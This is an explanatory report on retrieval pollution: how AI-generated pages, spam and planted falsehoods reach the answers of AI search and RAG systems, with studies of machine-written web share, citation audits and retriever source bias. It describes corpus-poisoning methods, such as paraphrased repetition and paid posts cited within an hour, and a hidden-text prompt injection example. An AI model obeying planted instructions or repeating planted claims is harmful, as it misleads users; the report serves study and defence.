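# Retrieval pollution: how AI-generated text, spam and planted falsehoods affect AI systems that answer from retrieved documents

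## What is retrieval pollution, and how does a bad page reach an answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers a question using documents that software has fetched for it as well as what it learned in training. AI search engines, chatbots with web search and research agents (which run many searches before writing a long answer) all work this way and are collectively called grounded systems. A grounded system's corpus is the collection of documents it can fetch from. Retrieval pollution occurs when a corpus accumulates material that makes the system's answers less accurate, less diverse or harder to trace.

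Some of this material is text that a language model wrote and nobody checked. Some is commercial spam, published to win visibility. The rest is falsehoods planted to change the answer to a chosen question, a practice researchers call corpus poisoning. These categories overlap, since a marketer can have a model write a thousand pages around one false claim. Google's spam policies forbid "scaled content abuse", the mass production of low-value pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google made explicit on 15 May 2026 that the same policies cover its AI answers.

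Machine-written text can be accurate, so it is not pollution merely because a machine wrote it. People also wrote plenty of false pages before language models existed. A false page can harm an answer only if a search returns it, and even then the answer may not change.

How pollution enters a corpus depends on who can add documents. Anyone can publish on the open web, while editors or librarians control a curated corpus, such as a digital library. A private corpus holds an organisation's own files, and the more likely problem there is that an employee saves an unchecked chatbot summary alongside the real records. Much of the research on corpus poisoning assumes an attacker who can write directly into the corpus. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* that on the open web, an account on an ordinary posting platform can be enough.

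### One question, step by step

In May, Google (2026) released a guide to its AI search features for website owners. One of its example questions is how to fix a lawn full of weeds. Suppose that somewhere on the web an invented page recommends spreading table salt on the lawn, because salt kills weeds and spares the grass. (It doesn't spare the grass.)

The salt page first has to get into an index, the database that a search engine searches instead of the live web. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, downloads the page, and other software decides whether to store it. Google warns site owners that not every page gets through these stages, and it lists low quality among the common reasons. It also groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group, so fifty exact copies of the salt page would probably count as one, though fifty reworded versions might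 be counted separately. A page must be in Google's index to appear in Google's AI answers, and a site must allow OpenAI's crawler for its pages to appear in ChatGPT's. These checks can stop crude spam, but they are less likely to catch a sober-looking page with one wrong sentence.

Next, the system rewrites the question. Google generates several related queries at once, which it calls query fan-out. Its examples for the lawn question include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". ChatGPT can search in several rounds. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. The system searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", looks at the results, and may then search for a particular drug by name. Rewriting can help a bad page. The salt page has little chance against every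 gardening site on the web, but it is a good match for the narrower query about avoiding chemicals. In the extreme case, the rewritten query hits a data void, meaning that few or no reliable documents address it, even though plenty address the user's original question. Google forbids site owners from writing a separate page for every fan-out query in order to manipulate its answers.

The retriever then picks candidates. One family of methods matches words, and its standard formula, BM25, gives a document $D$ this score for a query $Q$:

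$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{q\in Q}\text{IDF}(q)\cdot\frac{f(q,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(q,D)$ is the number of times the word $q$ occurs in the document, $\text{IDF}(q)$ is a weight that grows with the rarity of the word, $|D|$ is the document's length, $L$ is the average length in the corpus, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. With $k_1=1.2$, a common setting, and a document of average length, one occurrence of a word adds exactly the word's weight to the score, two add 1.375 times the weight, ten add 1.96 times, and no number of repetitions can add more than 2.2 times. Writing "weeds" a hundred times therefore helps very little. A page scores better if it is short and includes every word of the query, especially the rare ones. A language model can easily write such a page. To simulate a content farm, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses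 When AI Pollutes the Web*, told a model to act as a search-optimisation specialist and gave it the high-weight words from the genuine pages.

BM25 dates from the 1990s and is still in serious use. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), an agent scored 32.5 points higher when it searched a large collection with BM25 than when it browsed the raw files.

The other family of methods compares meanings. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the retriever returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) notes that such a retriever can find passages that share no words with the query, so the salt page need not contain the word "chemicals" to be retrieved. It can also return text that is close in meaning but off topic, a weakness that *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable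 Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems* (2026) contrasts with BM25's failure to recognize paraphrases. Many systems combine the two methods, and *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) observes that an agent with access to both may choose between them for each query. Neither method measures truth. "Salt spares the grass" and "salt kills the grass" share nearly all their words, and their embeddings tend to be close.

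A slower model, the reranker, now reorders the candidates. It usually processes the question and a document together, whereas an embedding retriever processes each document before the question is asked. In one pipeline in *Am I on the Right Track?*, BM25 finds twenty documents, a reranker sorts them, and the top three go to the model. A good page that BM25 ranked twenty-first never reaches the reranker. A research agent reranks after every search, as *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) describes, so a polluted page has many chances to get into one long answer. But reranking is also the first step at which a system can weigh plausibility. In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, a language model used as the ranker kept nearly all of the planted falsehoods out of the top ten, while under BM25 they took about a fifth of the places.

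The model may receive only part of a page. Full web pages quickly fill the limited amount of text a model can process at once, so many research agents cut them short. According to *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026), this can remove relevant content. If a reader's comment at the foot of the salt page points out the dead grass, the model may never receive that comment.

The model then writes the answer, and the effect of pollution at this stage depends heavily on its kind. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) found that plausible falsehoods mislead models more than irrelevant text does. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model adopts an outside error more often when the error matches a wrong answer the model already rates as likely. Salt is a familiar home remedy, so a page recommending it is a greater risk than one recommending, say, milk. A correct page from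 a reputable source may not help much. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models given conflicting documents relied mostly on relevance to the query and largely ignored cues about who had published them.

Studies disagree about how much repeating a claim sways a model. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave four models either one news report of a claim or three copies of that report under the names of different outlets. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted the claim 6% of the time with one report and 71% with three copies. Gemini Pro's rate rose much less, from 64% to 76%. But *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that most models heavily discount exact repeats. Paraphrased repetition seems to work more reliably. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models preferred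 it to independent evidence when no document disagreed, but resisted it much better when there was an explicit contradiction. This is a concern because language models make rewording easy, and reworded copies get past filters for duplicates.

Last, the system attaches citations, which are a poor record of what went into the answer. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined about 14,000 answers from spring 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited around ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. The logs recorded no search for 15.6% of all the answers, although search was switched on. If the logs are right, no polluted page could have affected those answers through retrieval.

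Readers also can't tell from a citation how much the page contributed to the answer. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) scored each cited page's influence on the answer from 0 to 1, based on shared wording, the number of references to the page, how early they came and how many paragraphs they covered. ChatGPT cited about 7 sources per question, with an average influence of 0.27, while Perplexity cited about 16, with an average of 0.06. Part of that gap may exist because an answer that uses more sources has less room for each, and the score measures resemblance, not cause. Still, a polluted page is probably more worrying as one of 7 citations than as one of 16.

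### Three ways to count

Because pages drop out at every step, the amount of pollution depends on where one counts. Pool share is the polluted fraction of the corpus, exposure share the polluted fraction of the documents retrieved, and citation share the polluted fraction of the documents cited. Suppose the corpus holds 30 pages on lawn weeds:

| Stage | Pages | Polluted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
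| In the corpus | 30 | 12 | Pool share: 40% |
| Retrieved | 10 | 6 | Exposure share: 60% |
| Cited in the answer | 4 | 1 | Citation share: 25% |

Exposure is higher than the pool share here because marketers wrote their pages to match likely queries. The citation share is lower because the model drew mostly on a university's gardening advice. The citation share could as easily have been 100% with a model that was worse at filtering out unreliable pages.

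These numbers don't measure whether the answer is right. Even if only one citation in four is polluted, that citation could be the salt page, and a reader who follows its advice in the answer will kill the lawn. The numbers also depend on what researchers count as polluted. Yu and colleagues, who use the same three measures but call them contamination rates, count every AI-generated page, accurate or not. For commercial systems, outsiders can usually measure only the share of citations that are polluted, because nobody can list every web page relevant to a question and companies disclose little about what their systems retrieved. Strauss and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's logs left out pages that its models had read but not cited.

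### What counts as a reliable answer

Epistemic reliability is how far a person can depend on a system for knowledge. In this report, it has four parts: the answer is correct, the cited source supports the claim, the sources are independent of one another, and the stated confidence fits the evidence.

A system's answers can stay correct even as its sources become less relevant and less independent. Suppose a system correctly answers that thick, healthy turf crowds out most weeds, and adds that experts agree. One of its four links leads to a page of lawnmower prices, and the other three lead to rewrites of a single blog post by a seed company. A test that scores only correctness would give this answer full marks. But if the blog post had been wrong, no second source would have exposed the error, and a reader who followed the links would have found either nothing relevant or the same claim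 three times. The simulation by Yu and colleagues produced this pattern on a larger scale, with accuracy holding at around 70% while machine-written pages rose to about 80% of what the system retrieved.

It is hard to make a system's confidence match its evidence. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) argues that a system that always gives one fluent answer may be less useful than one that can explain why it is unsure. Labelling the evidence is not enough to fix this. When *Copies Are Not Confirmations* added a note that the three reports came from one source, Gemini Pro never accepted the claim, though it had accepted a single unlabelled report 64% of the time. With the note, it also rejected true claims. It treated the note as a warning when it should have counted the three reports as one.

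### Two neighbouring problems

Model collapse is the degradation that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on the output of other models. It damages a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Retrieval pollution does not change the weights. A model trained only on careful human writing could still recommend salt if the retriever supplied the salt page.

Prompt injection also works through retrieved pages, but the planted text is an instruction. For example, a page might include white text on a white background instructing any AI system to recommend a certain weedkiller. Developers can try to stop a model from obeying commands it finds in documents, but this doesn't protect against the salt page, which contains no command, only the kind of evidence a grounded system is designed to use.

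Because retrieval pollution works through documents and not model weights, a new page can affect answers as soon as a search engine indexes it. Liu and colleagues invented an imaging technique and paid a vendor $14 to publish posts about it. Within an hour of delivery, Doubao, the chatbot of the Chinese company ByteDance, cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. That was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Removing pages also affects answers, but with a lag. In another experiment, the team deleted its articles after eleven days. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing deleted material when the measurements ended four days later, perhaps from cached copies.

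A page can alter a model's weights only when a developer trains on it, which may be months after publication. Deleting the page afterwards doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The developer has to notice the error, then retrain or correct the model. The same page can affect both retrieved answers and a model's weights if it stays online long enough for someone to collect it as training text.

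## How much of the web, and of what AI systems cite, is machine-written?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. In 2022, Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*. That was far too high for text on web pages, but it may have been less wrong for the internet as a whole, because online content also includes images, video and social media posts, which studies of web text leave out.

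Other published figures for web text run from 10% to 74%. Most of the spread comes from what the researchers chose to count.

### Pages, sites and articles

Most of the studies start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. It misses pages behind logins, and some paywalled publishers block it, so it probably underrepresents human journalism. The researchers then run each text through a detector, a program that uses patterns of wording to estimate whether a language model wrote it.

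In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 web snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They used Open Pangram, a free detection model from the company Pangram that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (machine), and counted every page that scored at least 0.2. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages met that threshold. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

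Both numbers describe the same snapshot. The first is lower because much of the web is old, and a retriever can still find a gardening page from 2015. The second is also less reliable, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and those pages aren't a random subset.

Visokay and colleagues also measured everything online at a given moment, but in all languages. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots, the earliest from 2019, and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. The machine-written share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. The second figure is less certain because Open Pangram detected only 36% of the machine-written texts in a test set of other languages.

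Studies of new material find higher shares. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examines the first archived copies of English pages that the Internet Archive collected between August 2022 and May 2025, using at most one page per site. According to Pangram's commercial detector, the share that was AI-generated or AI-assisted was about 35% by mid-2025. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing firm Graphite, covers only new articles and puts the AI share at 50%. That share had reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two, and has been roughly flat since early 2025. Graphite includes an article in the AI share only if most of its text appears to be AI-written or AI-assisted, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

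The machine-written share of all pages can keep rising even though Graphite finds that the share of new articles has levelled off. As long as half of new articles are machine-written and only a quarter of existing pages are, each year's additions raise the overall share. The faster growth since 2025 is harder to explain this way, but it may come from company websites, which a count of articles leaves out.

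*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites. It scored 15 prose pages from each with Binoculars, a free detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and trained a simple classifier on the spread of scores. Pooling pages helps because a detector that errs on one page usually gets most of the others right. On sites of known origin, the method wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human-written ones. Of the 117,069 sites in the sample, which spans 2020 to 2026, 7.3% consisted mostly of machine-written text. Among those that first appeared between January and July 2026, the figure was 20.9%.

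| Study | What it counts | Date | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, one page each | Mid-2025 | 35% |
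| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | New English sites made mostly of machine-written text | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |

A search engine's index holds old pages along with new ones, so the machine-written share of all existing pages is the closest estimate of the share among the documents a retrieval system searches. For a question about last week's news, the share among new pages is a better guide.

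Estimates depend as much on the definition of "machine-written" as on the choice of pages. In *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, Ong (2025) reports that the marketing-software company Ahrefs ran 900,000 new pages through its own detector. About 74% contained some machine-written text, but only 2.5% contained nothing else. Most new pages are apparently mixtures, so a study can report almost any figure between 2.5% and 74%, depending on how much machine-written text a page must contain to count.

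Machine-written text is also more common on sites with few links from well-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a score that is high for sites with many links from other well-linked sites. In the top tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained machine-written text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier, which holds 90% of all sites. The two lowest tiers accounted for 79% of the growth since December 2021. They include many small-business and personal sites, such as those of a dog-walking service in Louisville, a French roofing contractor and a Swedish rabbit breeder. If search engines favour well-linked sites, results for common questions should contain a smaller share of machine-written text than the pool as a whole. But the contractor's page may be the only source available for an obscure question about roofing.

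Much machine-written text seems to be published to make money. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive, such as advertising or a service for sale, on 80% of the mostly machine-written sites, compared with 60% of the others. One advertising account collected the revenue from 18 sites that together had more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single invented author.

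### Correcting for detector error

Detectors make two kinds of mistake. They flag some human text (the false positive rate, $f$, is the fraction of human pages flagged), and they miss some machine text (the sensitivity, $s$, is the fraction of machine-written pages caught). If the true share of machine-written pages is $t$, the share that the detector flags is

$$o = t\,s + (1-t)\,f$$

and solving for the true share gives

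$$t = \frac{o-f}{s-f}$$

Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's sampled pages from 2021. Hardly any web pages were machine-written that year, so nearly all of those flags were mistakes, and $f$ is about 1%. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught 72% of the machine-written English texts in RAID, a public test set, which gives an $s$ of 72%. With Pew's 10% as the observed share, the estimated true share is (10 − 1) / (72 − 1), or about 12.7%.

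The sensitivity is the weak point in this calculation, because Visokay and colleagues used a different cutoff from Pew's and test sets don't match the web. The true share would be 9.1% if the detector caught all AI-generated text and 18.4% if it caught half.

The same correction works for each type of web address. In the table below, the third column is calculated from the first two, using a sensitivity of 72%. The last column gives the estimates of Visokay and colleagues, which cover all languages.

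| Domain | Flagged by Pew's detector, 2021 | Flagged, early 2026 | Corrected | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.07% | 9.35% | 11.7% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.91% | 4.59% | 5.2% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.46% | 1.03% | 0.8% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.32% | 0.76% | 0.6% | 5.8% |

False positives matter most where machine-written text is rare. On .edu sites, the detector's usual error rate would account for nearly half of the pages it flagged in 2026. (The .gov figure is very rough because it depends on about five flagged pages out of 669.) In a similar example from He and Govindan, if 5% of sites are machine-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about one in six flagged sites will be human-written.

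Both studies find far more machine-written text on commercial sites than on university and government ones, but their estimates of the amount differ widely. Pew puts the machine-written share of English pages at 13% after correction, while the other study puts it at 33%, although both used the same main detector on pages from the same archive, a month apart. Undetected pages alone can't explain the gap, because Open Pangram would have to be missing more than 70% of the machine-written pages in Pew's sample.

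The estimates probably differ partly because they count different pages. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of what Common Crawl had captured. Pew's methodology mentions no minimum length. If the short pages contained no machine-written text, 33% of the longer pages would be only 19% of all pages. Pew's detection cutoff flagged about 1% of English pages from before ChatGPT, while the other team's flagged 4.5%, so the other team's probably also caught more of the lightly edited text. Visokay and colleagues also removed menus and footers before running the detector, which may have contributed to the difference.

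Without correction, some results would be absurd. Open Pangram flagged as machine-written 28.5% of the pre-2022 pages that combined English with another language, while Binoculars flagged 2.8%. The two detectors' mistakes on human text were almost unrelated, so Visokay and colleagues combined the detectors in one statistical model. Two versions of the same product can also disagree. The Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through both Open Pangram and Pangram's commercial detector, and they agreed on 96%, but two detectors flagging pages at random at the same low rates would have agreed on about 90%.

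Detectors also miss more machine-written text as language models improve. In 2025, He and Govindan's method caught nearly all the sites they had built with Wix, a commercial website builder that uses AI. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, the method caught none of 67 new sites. It also missed sites they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. He and Govindan therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. They suspect that newer models explain a dip in their data in late 2025, after the share of new sites identified as AI-generated had reached 25%. Pangram's commercial detector recognised every new Wix post they tested, but classifying 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

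### What AI systems cite

Machine-written sites are common in search results. The researchers He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025. Of the sites they could classify in the results, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top 20 for nearly two-thirds of the questions. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11.

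The most direct evidence on citations concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Lambert's *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated* describes a study by Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector. The company ran its detector on the pages that AI Overviews cited for 29,000 real search queries about health, finance, law and politics. The detector labelled 10.4% of the citations as AI-generated and 74.4% as human-written. The other 15.2% were broken links, videos, PDFs or pages with too little text. Excluding those raises the AI-generated share to 12.3%.

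About half of the cited pages were outside Google's top 100 ordinary results for the query. Of the cited pages outside the top 100, 12.8% were machine-written, compared with 7.7% of those in it. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, found that on the same kinds of queries, AI Overviews cited machine-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after controlling for search rank. The difference came mainly from pages outside the retrieved results.

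The study only observed Google's behaviour, so it does not establish that Google's model prefers machine-written text. The extra citations may come from query fan-out, in which Google splits a question into narrower queries. If marketers use language models to write pages for those queries, such pages would turn up more often even if the model had no preference.

Ong's study of AI Overviews shows how much the cutoff matters here as well. Ahrefs classified about 500,000 cited pages by the fraction of their text that its detector considered machine-written:

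| Count a page as machine-written if | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|
| All of its text is | 3.6% |
| More than 70% is | 11.5% |
| More than 40% is | 36.2% |
| Any of it is | 91.4% |

The claim in Ong's title, that AI Overviews cite AI-generated content more than human writing, depends on counting mixed pages as AI-generated. Pages the detector classified as entirely human-written outnumbered those it classified as entirely machine-written by more than two to one. Ong also found almost no correlation (0.017) between the machine-written fraction of a page and its position among the citations.

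Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary web interfaces, and collected 26,266 distinct links. They could extract text from 73% of the links, and the detector Pangram classified about 16% of those pages as AI-generated. Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). Nearly all of the pages it flagged came from sites outside the 25 that the systems cited most, but some were on well-known sites, including Reddit and PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers.

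The 16% is probably too low. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news, and it missed 31.4% of them. It made no mistakes on 200 human texts. With $f = 0$ and $s = 68.6\%$, the formula raises 16% to about 23%. This assumes that all 105 articles were machine-written, which the researchers could not confirm. If some were not, Pangram's miss rate was lower than 31.4% and the true share is closer to 16%.

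The highest figures come from *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026), a Graphite paper mainly about simulations of systems that retrieve their own output. Druck and Smith also used the detector GPTZero to check the pages ChatGPT cited in answer to about 1,000 questions. It classified 38.9% of the pages as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June, a larger increase than sampling error would explain.

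This is far higher than the 7.3% that Allaham and Diakopoulos found for the same chatbot. The kind of question probably accounts for much of the gap. Most of Graphite's questions asked for comparisons of products, businesses or other named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and marketers compete to appear in those answers. The machine-written share for these questions was 45.8% in June, against 27.5% for general questions such as how to improve one's personal branding. Druck and Smith also counted pages that GPTZero labelled as mixed. The 7.3% is somewhat too low because it is a share of all ChatGPT's links, including those whose text Allaham and Diakopoulos couldn't extract.

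An earlier Graphite study, which Axios reported in October 2025, found that 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited were AI-generated. The difference between the two results isn't evidence that the share doubled in a few months, because the earlier study used another detector, counted only articles, and required at least half of an article's text to be machine-written. The rise from January to June 2026 is better evidence of growth, because Druck and Smith asked the same chatbot the same questions both times.

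Many of these researchers have commercial ties. Originality.ai sells an AI-text detector, and its head, Jonathan Gillham, co-wrote the paper by Kakimov and colleagues. Ahrefs sells marketing software with a built-in detector. Graphite sells marketing services, including help with appearing in AI answers. Pangram let Visokay and colleagues and Dolezal and colleagues use its products for free, and both groups state that it had no say in their research. Companies that sell detectors benefit when customers believe that machine-written text is widespread, although Originality.ai's 10.4% is among the lower estimates. Pew and the two Northwestern University researchers, Allaham and Diakopoulos, have no obvious stake, but they also relied on Pangram's detectors, so any systematic errors in those detectors would affect their results too.

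### Are machine-written pages less accurate or less diverse?

None of these percentages measures falsehood, since detectors examine only style. The effect of machine-written text on the web's accuracy depends on how often it is wrong compared with the text it joins or replaces. Suppose 5% of human-written pages contain a serious error. If machine-written pages are equally reliable, the overall rate stays at 5% when they grow to 24% of the web. If they are wrong twice as often, it rises to 6.2%.

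Dolezal and colleagues tested whether machine-written pages were making the web less accurate. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, such as dates and statistics, and 50 people recruited online looked for evidence for or against them. The researchers then compared the share of refuted claims in each month with the amount of machine-written text that month. The two did not rise together; the correlation was −0.19, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Most of the American adults the team surveyed had expected more falsehoods.

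This is weak evidence that accuracy has held up. Each checker handled five articles, so the study covered at most 250, or about eight a month, which is too few to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6.2%. The test also gave every page equal weight, so a false page that ranks first for a common medical question could mislead many people while barely changing the average.

The results on diversity were mixed. Dolezal and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar the pages in each month's sample were to one another. In months with more machine-written text, the pages were more alike in meaning (a correlation of 0.47, p = 0.004). Pairs of machine-written pages were on average 33% more similar than pairs of human-written ones, though both averages were close to zero (0.070 and 0.053, where 1 would mean identical), as expected for random pages on unrelated subjects. Similarity of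 style did not change significantly, and neither did the frequency of links to outside sources, which help readers trace a claim to its origin.

The greater similarity in meaning may arise because machine-written pages cover similar subjects, as they would if companies used language models mainly for marketing. Each page could still say something different. For a grounded system, it matters whether pages on the same question now give the same answer. Testing this would require comparing pages on a single question, such as ten human and ten machine-written pages on how to get rid of lawn weeds, instead of random pages.

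## What happens when AI systems retrieve what other AI systems wrote?

Some retrievers rank a machine-written page above a human-written page that says the same thing, a tendency researchers call source bias. People publish chatbots' answers as web pages, which chatbots then retrieve, so a small ranking advantage could grow with each cycle. Three groups of researchers have simulated parts of this cycle. Depending on the simulation, machine-written pages displaced most of the human-written ones or the answers grew much more alike, but accuracy barely changed where the researchers measured it.

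### Source bias

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) coined the term "source bias" in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. For their experiment, they had Llama 2, an open model from Meta, rewrite every document in two standard test collections, one of 5,183 scientific abstracts and one of about 110,000 Wikipedia passages. They then put both versions into one corpus, so that each human document competed with its paraphrase. To check that the paraphrases kept the meaning, the researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing who had written which version. They judged the two versions equally relevant to the query in all of the scientific pairs and 98% of the Wikipedia pairs.

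The table gives the share of scientific queries for which each system put the right document first, in one version or the other.

| System | Human version first | Machine version first |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| ANCE (embeddings) | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| TAS-B (embeddings) | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| Contriever (embeddings) | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| monoT5 (reranker) | 19.7% | 39.7% |

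The reranker, which reordered BM25's top 100 results, had the largest bias. When ChatGPT did the rewriting, the embedding retrievers and rerankers still favoured the machine version, but BM25 put each version first equally often. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also describes word-matching methods' preferences as varying.

This design isolates style well, but it probably exaggerates the effect on a real search. When two documents have the same content, a tiny difference in score decides which ranks first. Web pages differ in content, and search engines also use signals such as links, so the same small bonus for style would change the order less often. He and Govindan found that sites with mostly machine-written text ranked slightly lower than other sites in Bing's results.

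### Why some retrievers favour machine-written text

Dai and colleagues suspected that the retrievers were rewarding predictable text. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $n$ words, where a language model gives the $i$-th word a probability $p_i$, it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

A low value means the text was easy for the model to predict. Machine-written text usually scores low because language models mostly choose likely words.

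*Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by having Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. At lower temperatures the rewrites were more predictable, and ANCE gave them higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections. The researchers also estimated the causal effect of perplexity on the scores of six retrievers on each collection. The effect was statistically significant in 10 of the 18 cases, and they describe it as relatively weak. The estimate assumes that rewriting affects the score only through perplexity. If the rewrites were also more concise or closer to the point, the method would attribute those effects to perplexity too.

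Later work found that source bias isn't a general property of embedding retrievers. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original result for retrievers trained on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search queries with passages people marked as relevant. But an earlier version of Contriever, without that training, put the human version first more often, by 27.7% to 22.7% on the scientific queries. Another untrained retriever, E5, favoured machine text on the scientific queries and human text on the Wikipedia queries. Training on human-written Wikipedia passages made all four retrievers in the study favour human text on the Wikipedia queries. When Contriever was trained on machine rewrites of the same passages, it favoured machine text instead.

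Xion and Nejdl also compared the perplexity of the two versions in each pair, using each retriever's own network to measure it. The more predictable version got the higher relevance score only about half the time, as it would by chance.

Their evidence that MS MARCO causes the bias is less clear. In three of eight comparisons, training on MS MARCO weakened an existing preference for machine text. The training also made two of the retrievers much worse. They ranked the right document first for about a tenth of the scientific queries, down from nearly half.

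*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 13 retrievers and 14 collections. Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on relevance labels like those in MS MARCO. These favoured machine text in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, although nine of the differences were small enough to be chance. General-purpose embedding models varied widely. GTE favoured machine text in 13 of the 14 collections, while BCE favoured human text in 12. The team then trained three of the remaining retrievers on MS MARCO. These three favoured machine text in 16 of 42 tests before this training and in 38 afterwards.

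They trace the effect to the labels. The passages that people marked as relevant in MS MARCO are more predictable than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from their human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns from the labels can therefore pick up a shortcut, so that its score for a query $q$ and document $d$ is roughly

$$s(q,d)\approx s_{\text{meaning}}(q,d)+s_{\text{style}}(q,d)$$

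Training a retriever raises the scores of relevant passages and lowers those of other passages, called negatives. If the shortcut explanation is right, the bias should shrink when the negatives are as polished as the relevant passages. Huang and colleagues tested this by taking negatives only from passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries. On a scale from −1 (only machine text in the top five) to +1 (only human text), the average preference was −0.023, compared with −0.109 when the negatives came from the rest of the collection. But the less biased retriever was worse at finding relevant passages.

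In another test, the team calculated the average difference $n$ between the embeddings of machine and human versions, scaled to length 1, and removed that component from every document's embedding $v$:

$$v'=v-\langle v,n\rangle\, n$$

This reduced the bias by between a third and nine-tenths, depending on the retriever, without any retraining.

Predictability is probably only one of several cues that retrievers learn from the labels. Its correlation with the relevance score was between −0.02 and −0.03 across millions of query-document pairs, which is too weak to predict which of two documents a retriever will rank higher. This may be why Xion and Nejdl's test found no effect.

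Companies rarely disclose how they trained their retrievers, so outsiders can't tell which commercial systems have the bias. The bias could also grow unintentionally if developers train new retrievers on a web that contains more and more machine-written text.

### Do models favour their own writing?

A language model can also favour machine-written text when selecting which retrieved pages to use and cite. It might favour machine-written text in general, its own text, or any page that agrees with the answer it would have given without retrieval.

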